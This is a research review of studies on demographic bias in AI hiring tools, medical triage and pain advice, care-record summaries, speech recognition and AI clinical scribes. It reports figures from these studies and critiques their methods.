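Job advertisements can pass bias on to later stages of hiring, since assertive wording in an advertisement can lower female candidates' scores. If an employer uses one model to draft the advertisement and another to score applicants against it, skewed wording from the first model could affect the scores, even if the second model treats names equally.

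### Interviews and online tests

Automated interviews often use software to turn speech into text, which a model then scores. The software can make more errors with non-native accents, as in the EDPS's example, and a speech impairment could cause similar problems. The model may then give a clear answer a low score because the transcript is garbled. An audit that only changes the names on clean transcripts would miss this, so a useful test has to start from recordings of people with different accents and disabilities.

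Some employers also assess applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, whose games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a predictive model to find applicants who played like at least 50 of the employer's current staff. These systems were not generative, but the data show what can happen when a hiring tool uses no names or CVs.

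Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A vendor's overall average can therefore hide a problem at individual employers, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. The researchers tested only for racial differences, so their results don't show how the games affect disabled applicants.

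### Do models prefer text written by models?

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested nine models on 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjustment for differences in length, style and content, the five models with the strongest preference were still 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time.

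Better writing does not seem to explain all of this. Three of the models preferred their own summaries even where human raters preferred the human-written one. The pattern was much weaker when the choice was between two models' texts, and GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

To estimate the consequences, Xu and colleagues had models shortlist four of ten CVs, with a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, and their advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. In the paired tests, however, the models saw only the summaries, so style had more influence than it would in a full application.

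A later study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the choice of writing model raised the average score by up to 0.45 points or lowered it by up to 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. The strongest preference any evaluator had for its own letters was then 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had practically none.

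Even small differences can keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used letters from Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of 25 strong candidates then lost their places, roughly as many as through random variation in the scores. The preferred letters were mostly easier to read and closer to the wording of the job advertisement, so applicants could reduce the disadvantage by editing their letters.

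The major chatbots have free versions, so it is doubtful that the losers are people who cannot pay for a good model and have to run a small one on their own computer, as Pagan and colleagues argue. People who write their own applications probably lose more, although their study included no human-written letters. If older people or another protected group use AI less often, a preference for AI's writing style could amount to indirect discrimination. Neither study measured who uses which tools.

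Employers can reduce the preference, but doing so may make evaluations less accurate. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 30. However, these two can outvote GPT-4o, and small models may judge candidates poorly, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the tests by Castleman and colleagues.

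### What happens when many employers use similar models?

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use one model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is 30%. With real models, the chance falls somewhere between these two figures.

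*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same errors on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

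Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 combinations of CV and job. Where human ratings were available, they compared how far each model's ratings deviated from them. These deviations had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because a mistake by the human rater makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

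They then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly assigned model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore helps a lot, but still leaves many applicants without an interview, some of whom may be unsuitable for the job.

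Bias accounts for only a small part of this agreement. Bone and colleagues compared ten models and found that post-training raised the average correlation between two models' choices by 0.38 for the part unrelated to race, sex or age, and by 0.09 for the part that reflected bias. Even so, 20.1% of older applicants lost most of their comparisons in at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

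In the pymetrics data, the same applicants were rejected repeatedly more often than if each decision had been independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. With independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumption. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect almost a year of applications.

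Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections by 108 large US firms looked independent. The comparison is not quite fair, because that experiment used fictitious CVs designed to be equally attractive. Real applicants differ in suitability, so some would face repeated rejection even from employers who decided separately. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

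A shared model can also benefit some applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the same number found work whichever models the employers used. With one shared model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured received many offers and could choose. People who could send only a few applications were also less disadvantaged. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled the chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. But the measure of how much applicants liked their jobs leaves out everyone who was not hired, including any qualified person whom the shared model wrongly rejected.

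## Do patients get different medical advice because of who they are?

A patient's sex, age or ancestry can help a doctor work out what is wrong, whereas an applicant's race or sex is almost never relevant to whether they can do a job. An auditor therefore cannot count every difference in medical advice as bias. Studies that keep the symptoms the same and change only who the patient is have found large differences in advice, small ones and none.

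### When a difference is correct

A characteristic is medically relevant if it helps the doctor identify the illness or choose the best treatment even after the doctor knows the symptoms, history and test results. Suppose doctors order a scan whenever the chance of a dangerous cause exceeds 2%. If a certain type of headache has a dangerous cause in 5% of 75-year-old patients and 0.5% of 25-year-old patients, a model is right to recommend the scan only to the older patient. Sex can matter in the same way. Sudden abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy, so she needs a pregnancy test, unlike a man with the same pain.

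Auditors have to set aside cases where sex is medically relevant before they compare men with women. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) excluded pregnancy complaints and did not swap the patient's sex in 22 other cases, such as prostate and ovarian problems. They also treat age as clinically relevant, so a model that isn't given the patient's age may judge urgency less accurately.

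Ancestry is relevant less often, and usually because it stands in for something a test can show directly. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, which can be a reason to test for it. Once the diagnosis is recorded, the patient's race no longer helps to judge how much pain relief they need. Other supposed racial differences are false. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of White medical students and residents, half of whom believed in nonexistent biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. The paper also cites a test of four commercial models from 2023, all of which repeated debunked ideas of this kind.

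Social circumstances can also justify different medical advice. A doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital, because the patient has nowhere to recover. But homelessness alone is no reason to order a psychiatric assessment for someone with a sprained ankle.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest test of general medical advice appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different descriptions of the patient but the same clinical details. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. Half of the cases were real and half were invented, according to Young and Matthews.

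Omar and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with doctors' judgement and with each model's answer when the case included no social or demographic description. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. These differences remained after a correction for the number of comparisons and, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, appeared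 in all nine models.

The six- to sevenfold figure may overstate bias because it compares the model's recommendations with doctors' judgement. If a model recommends mental health assessments too often for everyone, part of the ratio is unrelated to how the patient is described. Comparison with the case that leaves out the patient's description is a better measure of bias.

More care isn't always better, either, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can lead staff to take a physical complaint less seriously. For Black patients, the models' tendency was also the reverse of the human pattern, so an auditor who looked only for the familiar human bias would have missed it. Young and Matthews cite a matched-case study in which US emergency departments gave African American patients lower urgency ratings and longer waits than White patients.

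*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern with smaller effects. Ten models gave 136,000 answers about patients with bowel complaints, who were described in 34 ways. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control group, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for patients with low incomes. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that it recommended one for about 27% of the comparison group.

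### ChatGPT Health: no clear bias, but missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had made a misleading remark about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance or lack of transport. With 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, the test produced 960 responses. In each response, the service had to choose one of four triage levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

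Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on the service's urgency ratings. In cases with a single correct urgency level, the service rated urgency too low for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. But only 16 to 19 responses per group were too low, so the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to about 14 points higher than the rate for White patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the service showed resistance to such biases, but these data are too imprecise to support that claim.

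In one case, a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, gave the service his laboratory results. It under-rated his urgency in four of eight responses when he was Black and in one of eight when he was White. With so few responses, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time if race had no effect.

More seriously, the service under-rated emergencies for patients of every group. It did so in 33 of 64 responses, mostly by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those responses covered only two conditions, however, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service made no such error in 128 responses.

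The friend's or relative's remark did raise the share of changed recommendations, from 3.3% to 13.3%, in cases where doctors considered two levels acceptable. This could lead to unequal treatment even if the service ignores race and sex. If relatives play down women's symptoms more often than men's, for instance, a service that gives weight to their remarks will treat women worse.

### Was the test realistic?

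In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. The prompt made the service pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and answer even when it would normally have asked a question first. They tested five other models on an asthma case, with and without the four letters. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its responses with the letters and in all 25 without them. The two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

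This is strong evidence that a forced choice can produce errors. But the gain was much smaller across all 17 of their cases, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with messages that resembled those of real patients. They also report that the models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis in every trial, but this holds only for their own wording. With the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 9 of 16 variants. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they could not show that the format caused its errors.

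The objection matters less for the comparison between groups. The answer options were the same four for every patient, so the format alone is unlikely to create a racial gap, but it could hide one. Two patients may both get the option "within 24 to 48 hours" even if a free answer would have warned one of them more urgently. The test also stated race and sex outright and kept the writing the same. In the experiments by Kearney and colleagues, models gave users different medical advice after reading their earlier conversations, and a test with uniform wording cannot detect this.

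### EQUITRIAGE: the same patient as a man and as a woman

Young and Matthews created 9,346 pairs of patient records from real emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The records in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and both names were typical of the patient's racial group. Five models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for those who can wait. The share of pairs that received two different ratings ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%.

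The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the audit's flip rates and female-to-male ratios. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers removed the name, age and sex, which should have made the two prompts in each pair identical.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Man rated less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Flip rate without name, age and sex |
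|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 52 | 47 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 67 | 50 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 82 | 38 | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 61 | 66 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 210 | 228 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews attributed flip rates of up to 5% to random variation and concluded that all five models react systematically to gender. The last column casts doubt on this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when the two patients no longer differed. These figures could overstate the random variation in full prompts, because a model may be less stable when it lacks the patient's age. But Young and Matthews ran identical full prompts twice only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 ratings changed, so there is no evidence that a 5% threshold was high enough for the other four models.

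The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias than their number. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often; both ratios are statistically significant. Nemotron had a slight but significant tendency to rate the man as less urgent. Its ratio of 0.92 is closer to 1 than Gemini's, but it changes its ratings so often that the net effect is about as large. Per 1,000 pairs, Nemotron rated 18 more men than women as less urgent, while Gemini rated 17 more women than men as less urgent.

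The gaps were largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. For Gemini, the ratio was nearly five to one. Young and Matthews had expected equally large gaps for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios were only 1.45 to one for DeepSeek and 1.20 to one for Gemini.

The chest pain result could be medically justified, since heart disease is less common in women than in men of the same age and the audit removed only complaints tied to one sex. But this explanation fits Gemini poorly. The difference in heart disease between the sexes narrows with age, yet Gemini's ratio across all complaints rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. Under-rating is also more dangerous than over-rating, and women with acute heart problems already wait longer than men for evaluation.

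DeepSeek looked fair by another measure, calibration. Of the patients it placed at level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and the gap was at most 1.3 percentage points at every level. Both results can be true because a net shift in about 4% of pairs hardly changes the admission rate of a whole level. If the calculation included the swapped copies, the same patients were counted as both women and men, which almost guaranteed a small gap.

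Even a sound calibration result would not show whether the shift is wrong. If women with the same written record really needed admission less often, a calibrated tool would have to rate them lower. But admission records, like arrest records, may be unfair. A hospital would need to know how the patients fared afterwards to tell these possibilities apart.

The models also worked only from text, while a triage nurse can see how a patient looks, breathes and walks. Even Gemini, the most accurate of the five, matched the nurses' rating in 44% of cases.

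### Pain: 1,386 comparisons and no reliable difference

Six months later, the same two researchers published *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which found almost no bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning switched on and off, and collected 58,080 responses. A clinician wrote 50 of the cases, and the researchers drafted the other six with the help of Claude. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman from each of four racial groups, identified by an explicit label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids, and the researchers compared every group with White men.

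Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the 5% level before correction, and none were after it. If the comparisons had been independent, chance alone would have produced about 69 significant results. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all of them favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid 10 percentage points more often than White men.

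For pain ratings, this is good evidence of equal treatment, not just a failure to find a difference. In the clinician's cases, the study could rule out a gap larger than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker. For offering an opioid, the study could rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but a gap of more than 5 points in only 170. In the six drafted cases, the first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

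For comparison with human clinicians, the researchers cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. Their audit would probably have detected a gap of 11 percentage points in most configurations, but it could easily have missed one half that size. In addition, nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so few of their decisions were close enough that the patient's identity might have changed the outcome.

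The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than who the patient was. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for 6% of White men, and Llama 3.2 3B for 93%. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when it ran at higher numerical precision on a commercial server, though the server and its software also differed, so precision may not be the cause. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of one installation to judge another, even if both use the same model.

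### Why do the results differ?

Newer models may be less biased. In research on pain, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, while GPT-4 and an early Gemini did not in a test with 40 real cases. But the age of the models cannot explain why the two audits by Young and Matthews differ. The pain audit included Gemini 2.5 Flash and found no reliable difference, while EQUITRIAGE found that the later Gemini 3 Flash under-rated women.

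The ambiguity of the cases explains more. In the pain audit, differences between the clinician's cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in severity ratings, which left little for the patient's identity to influence. When an early version of the test stated the patient's own pain score, the models mostly copied it. Triage leaves more room for judgement, because nurses decide between levels 2 and 3 partly by their overall impression, which a written record lacks. In the ChatGPT Health test, too, the friend's remark had a significant effect only where doctors considered two levels acceptable. An audit of textbook cases will therefore find little bias, while one made up of borderline cases will exaggerate how many patients bias affects.

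Results also depend on which characteristic changes. The pain audit cites a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that compared the models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. As with age bias in hiring, developers may have focused on reducing bias by race and sex. Homelessness and substance use also have some medical relevance, and a model can easily treat them as relevant when they are not.

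Race still affects medical advice in some cases, however. Young and Matthews cite a study by Bouguettaya and colleagues in which four models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, changed their treatment recommendations in psychiatric cases when the text stated or implied the patient's race. This is consistent with ambiguity playing a role, since psychiatric diagnosis relies heavily on interpretation.

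The way an audit signals identity has a smaller and less regular effect. In the pain audit, explicit labels raised the ratings of Black patients relative to White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points. Names raised them in 12 configurations, by a median of 0.02 points. A single name can also create a false result. Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, almost entirely because of its ratings for one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If the audit had used only that name for White men, its results would have suggested a bias against them.

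In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's ratings changed with the stated sex even when the name stayed the same (ratio 1.57). Replacing the name with another of the same sex and race changed 9.9% of its ratings, but in no particular direction. For Gemini, changing only the sex or only the name changed more ratings (18% to 19%) than changing both (11.7%). Young and Matthews think that a name matching the stated sex gives the model a clearer signal of the patient's gender. A simpler explanation is that the single changes ran through a different service from the main test, which alone could have altered some ratings.

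Many audits also lack a noise floor, meaning a measure of how often answers change when the patient's demographics don't. The pain audit cites work by Purkayastha and colleagues in which demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. That rate is within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. In the pain audit itself, changing the patient changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt.

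Some of the studies conflict less than they appear to. Omar and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million outputs, so they could detect even slight differences. The ChatGPT Health test could have missed a racial gap of 14 points, so its null result doesn't rule out a bias as large as many that the bigger studies found.

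## Are health and social care records and health information biased?

Staff use care records to decide how much help to offer people they have never met. An AI-written summary can therefore lead to unequal care, even though it contains no patient rating like those from a triage tool and the model that wrote it makes no decisions about care.

### How a summary can discriminate

The simplest way a summary of care records can be biased is by omission. If it mentions a man's fall but leaves out a woman's, the manager who allocates home care cannot take her fall into account. Every sentence about her may be true, so checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the omission. Tone can also bias a summary. "He is unable to wash himself" and "she manages with some help" could describe two people with the same abilities, but the first suggests greater need.

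*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a clinical model may add assumptions about how a patient lives, feels pain or follows treatment, even when its answer to the medical question stays the same. These assumptions can influence how the next clinician interprets the case and which questions they ask first.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for these effects in real records from a London local authority. He took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written between 2010 and 2020, and used Llama 3 to produce a copy of each with the person's sex swapped. He excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts and checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and words, which left 617 pairs.

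Four open models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Two were from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B) and two from 2019 (BART and T5). This produced 29,616 summaries. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives this figure as the number of pairs. The table shows how often the two newer models used words from four lists.

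| Type of word | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. The 2019 models showed some gender differences. For example, T5 used "happy" 472 times for men and 346 times for women.

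Gemma's word choices differed more sharply between men and women. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 and 276 times, and "complex" 167 and 105 times. In one pair of summaries, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but only "health complications" for the woman. In another, it described the man as having a "complex medical history", while the woman's summary mentioned that she lived in a town house.

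These differences arose mainly because the models left information out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes…"). When length is limited, this leaves less room for the woman's condition, which could explain some of the missing detail, but Rickman did not test this.

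Gemma's summaries were more positive in tone for women than for men. A positive summary can make someone seem to need less help, so an auditor who looked only for negative language about women would have missed the problem. Tools for rating tone can also be biased. Rickman dropped one because it scored the original records differently after he swapped the person's sex.

Random variation is a weaker objection to these results than to those of many audits. *Compared to What?* (2026) finds that swapping a patient's gender often changes a model's output no more than a harmless rewording does. But random variation does not explain why Gemma's differences mostly ran in one direction, and Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 invented records. His tests of the word lists somewhat overstate the certainty because they treat words from the same record as independent.

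A more important limitation is that no social worker used the summaries to allocate care. The study shows that Gemma described the same needs differently for men and women, but it does not measure how many hours of help a woman would lose as a result. An in-person visit might correct some of the false impression.

Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. No published study seems to have repeated the test on a newer version, but newer and larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that summaries of life-story interviews differed by race and gender, for instance by emphasising work for Black women and leisure for White women. Larger models did not always reduce these differences.

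LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. Since two models of the same generation gave such different results, a council would have to test the one it uses.

### Who does speech recognition misunderstand?

Software increasingly writes the original record as well. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Anderson and colleagues in which transcripts contained 13.9 errors on average. About a fifth of these errors, or nearly three per note, carried over into the note.

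Researchers usually measure transcripts by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If a patient says "I don't take my blood thinner every day" and the software misses "don't", the transcript means the opposite of what the patient said, even though the error rate is only one word in eight, or 12.5%. The rate therefore measures how accurately the software transcribes someone's speech, but not how dangerous its errors are.

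Speech recognition error rates vary widely between speakers. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes a study of home health care by Zolnoori and colleagues, in which an Amazon transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies of dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control, often found error rates above 30% in moderate cases and above 60% in severe ones.

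The gap is less clear for cognitive impairment. A study cited in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found rates of 23% to 34% for older adults with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, and 15% to 34% for those without, depending on the task.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites research in which African Americans said they changed how they spoke so that speech recognition software would recognise them. A patient who has to do this while describing symptoms has a burden that other patients do not.

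Newer speech recognition software has not reliably closed the gap in error rates between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The average gap between mainstream US or southern British English and the accent with the highest error rate in each set ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases. For speakers whose English was influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS, which was built to cover more languages, had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper.

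Comparing with the worst accent makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical minority accent. The study included only 16 systems, so it could miss a moderate improvement. It also tested general speech recognisers, so a clinical scribe might do better or worse.

### When the transcript is correct but the note is not

Even perfect transcripts can lead to notes of unequal quality, because a language model may handle some ways of speaking worse than others. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested how 12 models rewrote medical cases told in three voices, one neutral and two more distinctive. The rewrites kept 96% of the clinical facts from the neutral voice, but only 84% and 81% from the other two.

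They also added about three unsupported clinical details per case in the distinctive voices, compared with fewer than one in the neutral voice. Nearly a third of these additions were stock statements that the patient did not have some symptom. Another language model counted the details, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

AI scribes can also copy interpreters' errors into clinical notes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors, ten in interpreting patients and ten in interpreting clinicians. Two commercial scribes were tested in August 2025. One repeated eight of the patient errors and three of the clinician errors, and the other repeated ten and two. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's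 remark about not hearing well, and a scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems".

A doctor who speaks no Spanish would also have missed that remark, and the study did not compare the scribes with doctors writing their own notes. One scribe recorded two symptoms that the patient had mentioned in Spanish but the interpreter had left out. A scribe that can process both languages could therefore make notes more accurate for these patients, although the two tested did so unreliably.

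### How often do scribes invent or omit something?

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one serious error that two AI reviewers could not dismiss, with a third settling disagreements. Many of these errors concerned allergies or medication. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, including one where the clinician had said they could not examine the patient. The scribes had no access to patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

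The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors when instructed to be strict and 79.0% when instructed to be lenient. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error. A hospital therefore cannot compare the error rates of two products unless they were measured with the same method.

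*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 AI-written drafts of their own notes. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5% and bias in 1.1% (four drafts).

The last figure is weak evidence that the notes were fair. A doctor who reads one note about a woman can spot an insulting phrase, but cannot tell whether the scribe would have described a man's pain in more detail. Rickman found Gemma's bias only by comparing summaries of the same records with the person's gender changed.

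None of these rates compares one group of patients with another. Koenecke and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), argue that scribe errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. The evidence on speech recognition makes this likely. Testing it would have to start from recordings of people with different accents, as with automated interviews.

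### Stigmatising words in drafts and final notes

Notes written by clinicians are not a neutral standard either. The review *Beyond Time Saved* points out that clinicians were already more likely to describe minority patients in stigmatising terms before AI scribes were introduced. AI scribes should therefore be judged on whether they reduce or worsen this bias.

Zhou and colleagues compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes from clinics at the University of California, Irvine, with the versions that clinicians signed. They searched for 251 terms that can sound judgemental and found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added a term in 8.2% of sections and removed one in 5.0%.

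The word list overstates the problem. "Control" alone accounts for about a third of the matches in the drafts, and it is often harmless, as in "blood pressure control". The terms clinicians added most often are more informative. They added "states" 1,176 times and "apparently" 853 times. Both words can suggest doubt about what a patient said, though "states" can also be a routine way to report it. The study counted terms for all patients together, so it does not show whether the editing affected some groups more than others.

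### AI notes in social work

Social workers use similar tools to draft case notes, care plans and legally required assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. According to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, 85 local authorities were already using one tool in early 2025. Many social workers said the tools saved them time, but most councils' evaluations focused more on productivity than on the quality of care.

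The institute warned that invented or inaccurate content could enter these records. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the British charity CARE, reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have entered official records. A later reader might take such a warning as grounds to restrict someone's independence or question their fitness as a parent. The institute also saw a risk of bias against people with less common accents or speech patterns. These reports show that such errors occur, but not how often they occur or whether they affect some groups more than others.

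### Preventive care and simulated respondents

Public health concerns whole populations, so even a slight bias in advice can affect many people. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 a survey that 137 US doctors had answered in 2017. The doctors had rated how likely they were to discuss cancer screening, dietary advice and similar services with two patients. Each model answered as 137 invented doctors whose age, sex and experience matched the real group.

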